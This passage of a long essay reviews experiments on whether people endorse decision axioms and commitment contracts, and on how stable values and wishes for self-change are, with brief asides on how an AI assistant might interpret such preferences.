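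| Rule | Selected it | Violations shown | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
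| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six controls | about 10% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In 47% of violations participants changed their lotteries to fit the axiom, in 13% they renounced the axiom, and in just over a third they left the conflict unresolved. In the rest, they combined these responses or made changes that still broke the rule. When participants restored consistency, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for a control axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they don't claim this of violations in general.

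People repaired 47% of their violations overall, but the share varied widely between rules. Questions about stochastic dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 violations, and without them the share repaired rises to about 59%. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet 85% of those who selected it broke it at least once, and they repaired a smaller share of violations than for any other rule.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Fatigue probably explains some of them, since participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met a violation of a given axiom and 40% the last time. The figures were 33% and 65% in a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, which produced more conflicts to review. But people can also want to keep both a rule and an exception to it, like a teacher who believes in one deadline for everyone and still gives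 a grieving pupil an extra week. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the decision theorists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler for the view that such conflicts are natural.

An online version with 500 participants, which tested only independence, suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. Participants had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they still wanted the lotteries they had chosen. In 40% of violations they kept both, perhaps because they were making an exception or did not see the contradiction.

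The online results are also much less favorable to the independence axiom. Participants selected independence more often than its reverse (75% against 25%), but when they broke a rule they had selected, they were equally likely to change their lottery choices to fit it, doing so in 31% of violations for either rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online participants a cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among those who scored below average, 36% resolved a conflict by changing their lotteries and 17% by dropping independence. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped independence. If people revised toward independence mainly because they thought harder, the better scorers should have done it more often. People who changed their lotteries also made their first click sooner than people who dropped the axiom,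 after 28 seconds rather than 41. They may have strongly preferred the axiom, or going along with a rule may take less thought than rejecting it.

### A re-analysis, axiom by axiom

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined how 86 papers used these results. They found that 55 cited them as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people will revise their choices to fit the axioms. They also obtained the original data and reproduced every main result. The original analysis had treated repeated answers from one person as independent and had given more weight to axioms with more questions, so they then corrected for both.

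Their measure is a reconciliation rate, calculated separately for each person and rule. If a participant breaks a rule in a fraction *a* of the relevant questions before revising her lotteries and a fraction *b* afterward, the rate is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. Someone who breaks a rule in two of four questions and repairs one of them has a rate of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5, or 50%.

With this measure, people were more likely to repair violations of an axiom than violations of its reverse only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no such difference for independence, stochastic dominance, branch independence or consistency, and conclude that the evidence doesn't support calling those violations mistakes.

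This is persuasive for independence, where the online experiment produced hundreds of violations and no sign of a difference. It is not persuasive for consistency, where participants repaired 79% of their violations, the highest share in the study. The comparison with the reversed rule fails there because few people selected a rule as absurd as "if you choose A over B, next time choose B over A", and those who did broke it only seven times. Bayle and colleagues say that this case needs a larger sample.

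In March 2025 they also ran an online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. They registered their analysis in advance, and all three original findings replicated. More people selected the axiom than its reverse, selecting it made no difference to how often people broke it (18% against 19%), and people repaired more of their violations of the axiom than of its reverse.

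The average reconciliation rate was only 21% for the axiom and 7% for its reverse, so even for one of the two most promising axioms, most violations remained after participants were confronted with them. Since 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its reverse, at least 29% must have selected both, although the two rules require opposite choices in every case they cover. Those participants' selections can't have been considered endorsements. Inattention is a likely cause, since online participants tend to be less careful, but a system that asked its users to tick the principles they believe in would have the same problem.

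Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why the axioms differ. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involve lotteries built out of other lotteries, and people may fail to see that they have broken such a rule even when shown the explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. These explanations are hard to combine, because a person can hardly reject a rule whose application she hasn't understood. They also call for different responses, since someone who has missed the point might welcome a clearer explanation, while someone who has understood it and disagrees would reasonably resent a second one.

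### Removing the silly rules

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design biased the results in favor of the axioms. Transitivity looks very appealing when compared with a rule that gives people the lottery they like less. The format of the lotteries also didn't show why anyone might want to break a rule. Participants could revise only if they had selected an axiom and then violated it, so the analysis excluded people who had rejected the axiom from the start.

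One reason to break a rule is to avoid regret. In one of their problems, a random draw determines which column of the table pays out:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regretting a missed prize may choose B over A, because with A she might get €5 when B would have paid €14. She may choose C over B, because with B she might get €3 instead of €9. But she may also choose A over C, because with C she might get €9 instead of €24. Her preferences form a cycle, though she can explain each choice. In an earlier experiment with half these payoffs, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made these same three choices.

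Herweg's team ran their experiment in Bonn in 2022. They tested transitivity, consistency, branch independence and stochastic dominance, included no reversed rules, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. Their main analysis uses 237 participants, who saw how the lotteries' payoffs corresponded to one another. Every participant reviewed all their choices for an axiom at once, whether or not they had selected or broken it.

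Support for the axioms fell to an average of 61%. It stayed high for stochastic dominance, at 83%, but was 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. The missing controls may not account for the whole drop, because the new descriptions of the axioms were also more precise. Once again, people who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't (41% against 39%).

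Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ends up declining the axiom and still breaking it. They treat each person's record on one axiom as a case. About a quarter of the cases fit one of these descriptions, and of those, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Most of the remaining cases involved no violation.

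When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had declined an axiom at the start, as in the original study, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two teams is therefore about which people to count. Many violations look like mistakes among people who say they want an axiom, but most of the clear cases look deliberate when everyone is included.

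However, "intentional" is a strong word for some of these cases. A participant counts as an intentional violator if she declined an axiom, broke it, and clicked through the review without changing anything. She may have rejected the axiom, but she may also have wanted to make her own decisions, or been tired after a session that lasted 90 minutes on average. In 90% of all cases, participants ended with the same view of the axiom that they had at the start. Herweg and colleagues reply that intentional violators changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of cases, compared with 3% when the violation was a mistake, which at least shows that a good number of them were paying attention.

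### Inconsistency without a rule

Researchers can also show people a conflict without asking them to endorse a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical investments for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The students faced essentially the same decision in different forms. In one form, for example, an investment might go up or down, and then up or down again. In another, the students saw only the final amounts and their probabilities.

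When a student chose differently in two forms, she saw both answers together and said whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both or different things. She could then change one answer, both or neither. She also reviewed some pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether students would change answers simply because someone had asked.

Students who took part in both sessions revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original violations were mistakes.

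Repeated reviews failed to reduce violations of only one of their axioms, which requires a person at a given decision point to choose the same way whether or not she can see how things might have gone earlier. For example, an investor at 50 with a certain sum should make the same choice whether or not she knows that her portfolio could have done better. This result fits with the regret example, since people seem to care about what might have been and to stand by that concern.

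The exception is also evidence against the objection that students inferred from the question what the experimenter wanted. If they were only complying, they should have complied on this axiom too. But Benjamin and colleagues accept that any procedure that helps people see an inconsistency also puts some pressure on them to remove it. Reviewing pairs that agree doesn't take that pressure away, because a student whose answers match has nothing to fix.

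### A slip corrected or a wish produced

A participant who changes her lottery choices to fit an axiom raises the same question as the gambling students who gave in when the experimenter interviewed them. She may have held the standard all along and corrected a slip, or the confrontation may have created her wish to be consistent, in which case the standard is also a constructed preference.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants selected transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives before anyone had shown them a violation, and later sided with those axioms far more readily than with the reversed versions. This is the best evidence that they already held the standard and weren't blindly obeying rules. Their frequent violations don't refute this, because people can break a standard they hold, just as careful writers who hate typos still leave them in their drafts. The lotteries also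 came from studies in which people had already made mistakes, so violations were likely.

But the selection stage shows only that participants endorsed the rules before the conflict arose, not that they held those views before they were asked. Most had probably never considered whether their choices among lotteries should satisfy independence, and they had a diagram and a short explanation to go on. A student who thinks "yes, that seems right" after 30 seconds is in much the same position as the man who agrees in a survey that he would like to enjoy opera.

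Selecting a rule was not linked to obeying it in the Ohio laboratory, in either online sample or in Bonn. This also counts against the idea that the rule was already guiding people's choices. People might sincerely hold a standard but find it too hard to apply without help, which would explain the result for independence. That explanation is weaker for the rule about irrelevant alternatives, which is about as simple as a rule of choice can be.

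For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, the most likely explanation is that people come to the experiment with a rough sense that their choices should be consistent, and the experiment turns it into a definite rule. They can recognize a violation when they see one, much as a native speaker can hear that "a red big ball" is wrong without knowing any rule about adjective order. There is little sign that people have even a rough sense of independence. They approve of it in the abstract, but keep it or give it up depending on the argument they have just read, and they revise toward its opposite about as often as toward it.

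Whether a person already held a standard or only agreed to it when asked matters if someone else will enforce it. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether an adviser could improve a client's retirement account by holding her to the axioms, and suggest that giving a person something she didn't choose might make her better off if she wants her choices to satisfy independence. An AI system that managed the account could do this thoroughly and without her noticing. The system would be correcting her slips if she had held the standard all along, but it would be replacing her choices with its designer's theory if she had only agreed to the standard on a sign-up screen, where half the users might also have agreed to the opposite.

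Even if a client sincerely wants her choices to be transitive, her adviser can't infer from that which option she would rank first. If she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, any of the three could come out on top, depending on which choice she reverses. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's first stage, the rule produced a definite answer only because the procedure took two of a participant's choices as given and overrode the third. In the review stage, nothing was fixed, so participants had to decide which choice to change.

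Benjamin and colleagues found something similar in the retirement choices. Reconsidering made the students' answers much more orderly, reducing the estimated variance of random error by 70%, but it did not make the students systematically more or less cautious. They removed the contradictions because they wanted to be consistent, but they had to rely on their other preferences to decide how much risk to take.

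None of these experiments measures how much people care about a standard when they aren't asked about it. Selecting an axiom cost participants nothing, and the experimenters pointed out every violation to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest letting people pay for a rule to be applied to their choices. Paying would show that someone wanted the rule and expected to break it without help.

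## Contracts that bind a later self

People can also put money at stake to hold themselves to a rule. A woman who suspects that she will skip the gym might give a friend $80 and tell him to keep it unless she goes 12 times this month. Economists call this a commitment contract. She gains only a stronger reason to do what she already wants herself to do, so the contract puts a price on her preference about her own later choices. The students who selected axioms in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment did not risk their own money in this way.

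Someone who signs a contract to exercise may not care whether she ever comes to enjoy exercise, as long as she does it. Such a contract is therefore usually a commitment she endorses, with a penalty attached, rather than a second-order preference.

### What signing up reveals in theory

Suppose someone can have $80 outright, or $80 only if she goes to the gym at least 12 times. If she trusts herself to act as she now wants, she has no reason to accept the condition. She can take the money outright and still go 12 times, and if she catches the flu she keeps the $80. The conditional offer should appeal only to someone who expects her later self to choose badly by her present standards and wants to give that self a financial reason to go. So economists often treat choosing the conditional offer as evidence that people know they will be tempted and don't want to give in.

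The usual model of temptation says that people discount all future benefits by a factor β when the costs are immediate. They may also misjudge their own β. In Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, the average gym member values the later health benefit of a visit at $9.66, has a β of 0.55, and believes that it is 0.84. When the day comes, the benefit feels like 0.55 × $9.66 = $5.31, though she had expected it to feel like 0.84 × $9.66 = $8.11. What she does depends on how much trouble it is to go that day:

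| Cost of going that day | Wants in advance to go | Expects to go | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $9 | Yes | No | No |
| $12 | No | No | No |

The $9 days give her a reason to sign a contract. She doesn't foresee the trouble with the $7 days. Even when judging in advance, she would rather stay home on the $12 days, and a contract may punish her for doing so.

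If she expects many $12 days, the contract is a bad deal. Carrera and colleagues model a single visit whose cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If the cost exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody who believes her β is 0.8 or higher should want any such contract. In theory, commitment contracts should therefore be rather unpopular, but across the studies they reviewed, an average of 37% of people accepted contracts with penalties and 45% accepted contracts that removed options. Acceptance of penalties averaged 22% when people risked their own money and 47% when they risked money the experimenter had given them.

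### A locked savings account

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) is the best-known field study of commitment. It was run with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients a savings account that locked their money until a date or balance they chose. They could not change that choice later, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and differed only in the lock, the savings goal and an optional locked box for small change. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

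Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or a larger sum in seven. Someone who is impatient in the first case and patient in the second seems to have a temptation that a lock would help with. About 27.5% of clients answered this way. Women who did so were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the estimate is only weakly statistically significant. For men the difference was 4.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Another 19.8% of clients were more patient about today than about six months ahead. Ashraf and colleagues regard this pattern as mostly noise, and if noise works in both directions, some of the 27.5% is noise too.

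After a year, the balances of clients offered a locked account, including those who declined it, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. That was about 80% of their starting balance. Another group received the same home visit and set savings goals but was not offered the account. Compared with this group, the extra growth was 288 pesos, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There was clearer evidence that clients offered the account were more likely than this group to have increased their savings at all, by 5.6 percentage points. The lock seems to have had some effect beyond the encouragement, though its size is uncertain.

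The account holders' later behavior is mixed evidence about what they had wanted. Half of the accounts never held more than the 100-peso opening deposit. But of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, clients rolled over 109 and withdrew the money from one. Inertia may explain part of this, though people who had resented the restriction would presumably have taken their money out.

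Some clients may also have been protecting their savings from relatives. Ashraf and colleagues find the evidence for this unclear, partly because single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open an account. A summary of their related work, *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered their own locked account. A woman who locks up money so that her husband can't spend it has a good reason to sign, but that reason isn't evidence about her second-order preferences.

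Signing up can also do harm. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports another Philippine experiment, in which low-income savers could choose both a schedule of deposits and the penalty for missing it. Fifty-five percent of those who signed up defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

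Carrera and colleagues tested the usual interpretation of take-up by offering people opposing commitments. Their participants were 1,248 members of a fitness center affiliated with a private university in the American Midwest. Each member completed an online session, and the researchers then tracked their visits for four weeks.

In the session, members chose between a fixed $80 and $80 they would get only if they went to the gym at least 12 days. They also chose between a fixed $80 and $80 they would get only if they went 11 days or fewer. Members in the first two of the experiment's three waves answered similar pairs of questions with thresholds of 8 and 16 days.

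When offered contracts to go more often, 64% of members accepted the 8-day contract, 49% the 12-day one and 32% the 16-day one. In the last wave, Carrera and colleagues offered randomly selected members $80 for making 12 visits, whether or not they had wanted the contract. The offer increased attendance by 3.51 visits among those who had wanted it.

The conditional payment increased attendance by 4.04 visits among members who had *not* wanted the contract, so a large effect on behavior is not evidence that people had wanted to change. And between 27% and 34% of members, depending on the threshold, accepted a contract to go *less*. Many researchers would have stopped before finding either result and concluded that members knew about their weakness and wanted help with it.

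Nearly half of the gym members who committed to going more also committed to going less at the same threshold. At the 12-day threshold, such a person turns down a guaranteed $80 twice, once for a contract that pays $80 only if she goes at least 12 days and once for a contract that pays $80 only if she goes fewer than 12. A few people might have a reason to limit their exercise, such as a student who goes to the gym to avoid her thesis, but no single view about how often to exercise explains both choices. Members who accepted one contract were also more likely than others to accept its opposite, whereas people with a definite goal should have accepted only one.

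Carrera and colleagues rule out several simple explanations. Members did not generally misread "fewer" as "more." Those who expected to visit more thought they were more likely to meet the contract for more visits and less likely to meet the one for fewer, even among members who took both. Only 3.5% failed a question designed to catch inattention, and excluding everyone who had failed a check or made an obviously bad choice lowered the demand for "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Expecting to stay under the limit anyway was not the main reason members accepted these contracts, since those who expected to exceed it by two or even four visits were nearly as likely to accept.

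### Noise and social pressure

One remaining explanation is that members found the contracts hard to evaluate and made random errors. Such errors inflate take-up even when they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes. Nine in ten of those who want it accept, which is 4.5% of everyone. One in ten of the 95% who don't want it also accept by mistake, which adds 9.5%. Take-up is then 14%, nearly three times the share of people who want the contract. If some people make more errors than others, they will also be the ones who accept both contracts.

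The other explanation is social pressure. Some people like to say yes to offers, feel awkward refusing, or assume that a university wouldn't offer them something useless. Members who were trying to guess what researchers studying gym attendance wanted should have refused the contracts to go less. A general readiness to accept offers would explain why they took both those contracts and the ones to go more. Carrera and colleagues can't say how much of the take-up came from this readiness and how much from error.

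The design may have encouraged both. In the first two waves, there was a combined 1% chance that the choice that counted would come from the contract questions or from the reward schemes that the researchers drew at random, and the instructions told members that cheaper options were more likely to come up. Members had little reason to think hard about an $80 penalty that would almost certainly never apply. A client of the Philippine bank who locked up her own money had much more reason to be careful.

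To find out whether members wanted to change their behavior at all, Carrera and colleagues used another method. They asked each member how often she would go to the gym if she earned a certain amount per visit, and how large a fixed payment she would give up for that reward. Suppose she expects to go 8 times at $2 a visit and 9 times at $3. If all she cares about is the money and her own convenience, the increase from $2 to $3 is worth about $8.50 to her, the average of 8 and 9. If she would give up $10 for it, the additional $1.50 is what she would pay for the push. In symbols, with *w*(*p*) for what she would give up for a reward of *p* per visit and *α*(*p*) for her expected visits, the premium for an increase of Δ is

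[*w*(*p* + Δ) − *w*(*p*)]/Δ − [*α*(*p* + Δ) + *α*(*p*)]/2.

Random errors make this number too high for some people and too low for others, so they cancel in the average. The average premium was positive and implied that members would pay about $1.78 for their later selves to make one more visit. So as a group, they wanted to exercise more than they expected to. But a member whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract, and members who overestimated their future attendance were more likely to accept one than those who predicted it well.

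Some members saw a graph of their past visits and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Their forecasts became more realistic and their average premium rose, but their demand for contracts fell. They seem to have realized that they needed encouragement to attend and that they would probably lose the $80.

The premium is also an unreliable guide to what a particular person wants. It was negative in a third of the individual observations, which Carrera and colleagues attribute mostly to error rather than a desire to exercise less. The method can show that a thousand gym members want help on average, but not whether one of them does. An AI assistant that asks a user "Shall I block the delivery apps after ten?" has the opposite problem, because it gets an individual answer but can't tell whether a yes is considered or just polite. As a check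 like the one in the gym study, it could ask on another day whether the user would like a penalty for *not* ordering. If the user said yes to both, the assistant would have good reason not to block the apps.

### A plan to measure the same wish three ways

If take-up depends on error, it should also depend on how researchers ask. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, point out that acceptance rates in earlier studies range from 11% to 93%. Rates appear highest in studies where people ranked the options and lowest in those where they put a price on them. But the studies also differ in their participants and in what they offered, so the method of asking may not explain the difference in rates.

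The researchers planned to ask about 200 people to consider a five-day challenge to eat less meat and fewer carbohydrates, and to state their preferences among seven versions of a food-ordering website that differed only in which categories of meals they displayed. Preferring a version with fewer categories would show a desire for commitment, and preferring one with more would show a desire for flexibility. Participants could also be indifferent. They would rank the versions, price them and choose between pairs of them, then repeat all three tasks. Half would later order five meals from one of the versions.

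This is close to the gambling experiments, but it applies the same test to a preference about one's own future choices. It would check whether that preference is stable as well as consistent. Suchy and Toussaert also planned to ask participants which method they would recommend for measuring their own preferences, to learn whether people have a view about which of their conflicting answers should count.

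The study was due to run in November 2024. Its registry entry, last updated in August 2025, marks it as completed but lists no results, so it is still unknown whether people want the same restrictions when asked differently.

### "As judged by themselves"

Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting the 12-day contract left members worse off by $18.69 on average. Thirty-five percent of them missed the target, so the average person forfeited $28, which outweighed the benefit of a few more visits. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have increased overall attendance by as much, with less effort and greater health benefits.

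These estimates assume that a person's long-run preferences are right and her reluctance on the day is an error. Carrera and colleagues note that other economists dispute this assumption. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, calls it normatively ambiguous whether a person with such conflicting preferences chooses better in advance or in the moment. As with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, someone has to decide which preference to treat as the person's own.

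The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to leave that decision to the person. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they defend policies that steer people without forbidding anything, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan they can leave, as long as the policies make people better off "as judged by themselves." The gym experiment shows that even a freely chosen contract may not meet this standard, because a person can accept a contract she would reject if she understood it better.

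The economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, raised a more basic objection in a 2016 paper on what they call preference purification. They argue that behavioral economists picture a person as an inner rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. To find out what someone really wants, the economist subtracts the mistakes. But psychology gives no account of this inner agent. Consider a customer who picks cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria display and fruit when the fruit is there. He may be attentive, well informed and perfectly self-controlled, and simply find cake more appealing when he sees it first. In that case he has made no mistake to subtract, and the question of whether he really prefers cake or fruit has no answer.

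Sunstein replied in 2018 that people often have a clear preference in advance, as when a driver wants the quickest route, and that others know they have a self-control problem and would welcome help. He accepted that the standard doesn't give a single answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the policy itself shapes what they later prefer. This is a large concession when preferences are constructed, because an intervention can produce the approval that seems to justify it.

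Both sides can use the gym experiment. The average member would pay something to exercise more, which supports Sunstein's claim that people want help. Sugden could point to the members who accepted both contracts, which is what one would expect of people with no settled view about how much to exercise. Carrera and colleagues describe the same behavior as error. They model each member as having a true value for each contract, plus a random disturbance, and so assume the inner agent whose existence Sugden disputes. The choices alone can't show whether members misread a value they already had or came up with one on the spot.

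Members with higher attendance goals were still more likely to accept contracts for more visits and less likely to accept contracts for fewer, so their choices were not random. This suggests that many members had a real but vague wish to exercise more, which was too weak to determine whether they should risk $80 on 12 visits. Such a wish gives an assistant enough reason to suggest a morning class, but not to impose a penalty.

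Experience may make the wish to bind a later self more definite. According to Carrera and colleagues, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found that data-entry workers with signs of a self-control problem were more likely to choose commitment contracts, but only after repeated exposure to them. Renewing a contract after living with it is therefore better evidence of that wish than signing one for the first time.

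## Values, moral judgments and wishes to change oneself, measured over time

Psychologists have surveyed the same people about their basic values over many years, and about their wishes to change their own personalities over several months. More recently, a group studying AI had people make the same moral choices repeatedly over several days.

To serve as an anchor, second-order preferences should be at least as steady as the first-order preferences they are supposed to settle. In one study, young adults' value scores correlated at 0.77 across four years, while people who repeatedly faced the same hard moral choice departed from their usual answer about a fifth of the time within two weeks. This comparison doesn't show that second-order preferences are steady enough, because value scores don't measure them and would probably look steadier than single choices even if people were equally unsettled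 about both.

### Keeping one's place in the group

Researchers use "stability" to mean at least three things. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to one another, and researchers measure it by correlating everyone's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means that nobody changed places, and 0 means that the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. Mean-level stability means that the group's average doesn't change. The third meaning is the consistency of one person's priorities, which researchers measure by correlating her ratings of all her values at one time with her ratings of the same values later.

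These can come apart completely, as in this invented example with ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Achievement at 25 | Security at 25 | Achievement at 35 | Security at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Rank-order stability is perfect for both values, since Ana always gives the highest rating and Cara the lowest. But the average rating of achievement has fallen by two points and all three people now put security first, so an assistant that kept steering them toward promotions would be wrong about all three.

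In *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004) had 298 college students rate the importance of their life goals six times over four years. Rank-order stability was high, but the average importance of most goals fell.

### Values over eight and twelve years

Most recent studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbors such as conformity and security share a goal, while conformity and self-direction conflict.

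In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. On average, power, conservation values (such as security) and self-transcendence values (such as benevolence) became more important to respondents, and achievement became less so. For three quarters of respondents, the correlation between their earlier and later orderings of values was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second, while the remaining quarter reordered their values considerably.

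The figures are lower in a longer and more varied study. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full 12 years. A person's first and last rankings of their values correlated at 0.61 on average, but the correlation was below 0.47 for a quarter of the participants, and a few people almost reversed their priorities. People born after 1980 were the least consistent.

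The correlation was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and no lower between surveys three years apart. If changing values were the main reason it fell short of 1, it should have been clearly lower over longer gaps. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from unreliability, meaning influences on an answer that are unrelated to the underlying attitude, such as mood, hurried reading or indecision between a 5 and a 6.

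A rough calculation separates measurement error from real change. If a correlation after *t* years equals the reliability of the scores multiplied by *s* to the power *t*, where *s* is the true year-to-year stability, then correlations of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12 imply a reliability of about 0.54 and an *s* of about 0.98. The underlying values would correlate at about 0.81 over 12 years, nearly twice the observed figure. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) applies similar reasoning to a study by the psychologist Lowell Kelly, who tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again 20 years later. It compares the couples' 20-year correlations with one-year correlations and finds that values are not perfectly stable.

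Studies agree that average values continue to change in adulthood. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same Dutch panel but kept people who had missed surveys, giving them 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70. Universalism became more important relative to other values throughout that age range. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found in two long-running German panels that adults' values keep developing, though more slowly than earlier in life.

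### Which of these are second-order

The Dutch questionnaire asks people to rate the importance of things such as "a world at peace" or "a comfortable life" as guiding principles in their lives. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the values in Schwartz's theory as socially desirable goals that people pursue. A ranking of goals is a first-order preference, however abstract the goals. A man who rates pleasure highly may wish he cared less about it, and his answers wouldn't reveal that.

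Respondents rate how far a goal guides them, which is different from whether they want it to. The phrase "guiding principle" still brings the ratings close to endorsed commitments, and some respondents may well answer by reporting what they endorse.

Moral choices are first-order too. Someone who decides which of two patients should get a kidney is ranking outcomes, and the seriousness of the decision doesn't make it second-order.

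Wishes to change oneself are the clearest second-order preferences of the three, but some are wishes to change something other than one's preferences. A personality trait is a pattern of thoughts, feelings and behavior, so a shy man who wants to be more outgoing may want to *want* company, or he may already want it and wish he were better at small talk.

### Wishes to change oneself

Wishes to change oneself are very common. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, cite surveys in which 85% to 95% of people wanted more of each of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 character strengths, such as kindness and creativity. On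 average, people wanted more of all 24.

It is much harder to find out whether people who want to change a trait still want to change it later. Hudson and colleagues had 377 students rate their own traits every week of a 15-week semester, but asked only in the first week which traits they wanted to change. Gander and Wagner also measured these wishes only once. Lücke, Quintus and colleagues, in *You can’t always get what you want*, followed 382 younger and older German adults for two years and measured their traits four times. They collected some later ratings of the wishes but analyzed only the first. Hudson's and Lücke's teams studied whether the wish predicts a change in personality, and Gander and Wagner studied what predicts the wish. None of them reports how stable the wish was, so there is no retest figure to compare with those for values.

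Even if a retest figure existed, it could mislead. Suppose 90% of people say they want to be more conscientious each time a researcher asks, and each person's second answer is independent of the first. Then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of people would still give the same answer twice. A retest figure would have to exceed 82% to show that individuals keep their wishes.

People's wishes to change themselves also depend on how researchers ask about them. When asked an open-ended question, such as whether they would like to change any aspect of their personality, about two thirds say yes. Hudson and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaires don't create these wishes, and it is for the people who said yes. But when a questionnaire names a trait, even more people want to increase it. Some of them, like a man who agrees in a survey that he would like to enjoy opera, probably had no such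 wish until they read the question.

A wish to change may also disappear because it has been fulfilled. Lücke and colleagues report that the main predictor of wanting more of a trait is having little of it. Suppose a woman rates her self-discipline at 2 out of 5 and would like it to be 4. A year later she has reached 4 and wants no change. Her answer to "Do you want to be more disciplined?" has gone from yes to no, although her ideal has not changed. Someone with the same ideal who lapsed from 4 to 2 would go from no to yes. A study of second-order stability should therefore ask people what they would ideally be like, as well as how much they want to change.

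Direct evidence is missing, and the indirect evidence on whether the wishes last long enough to have effects is mixed. *Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait at the start tended to report growth in that trait. Later, Hudson and colleagues offered students small weekly challenges, such as introducing themselves to someone new. Students changed as a result of completing the challenges, but not as a result of just accepting them.

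Over longer periods, the link between wanting to change and changing mostly disappears. Lücke and colleagues found no consistent connection between people's wishes and changes in their traits over two years, even for wishes they considered important and feasible. The University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* describes a study in which about 360 college students and a group from the general population wrote down what they wanted to change. When researchers surveyed the students six months later and the others a year later, neither group had made those changes.

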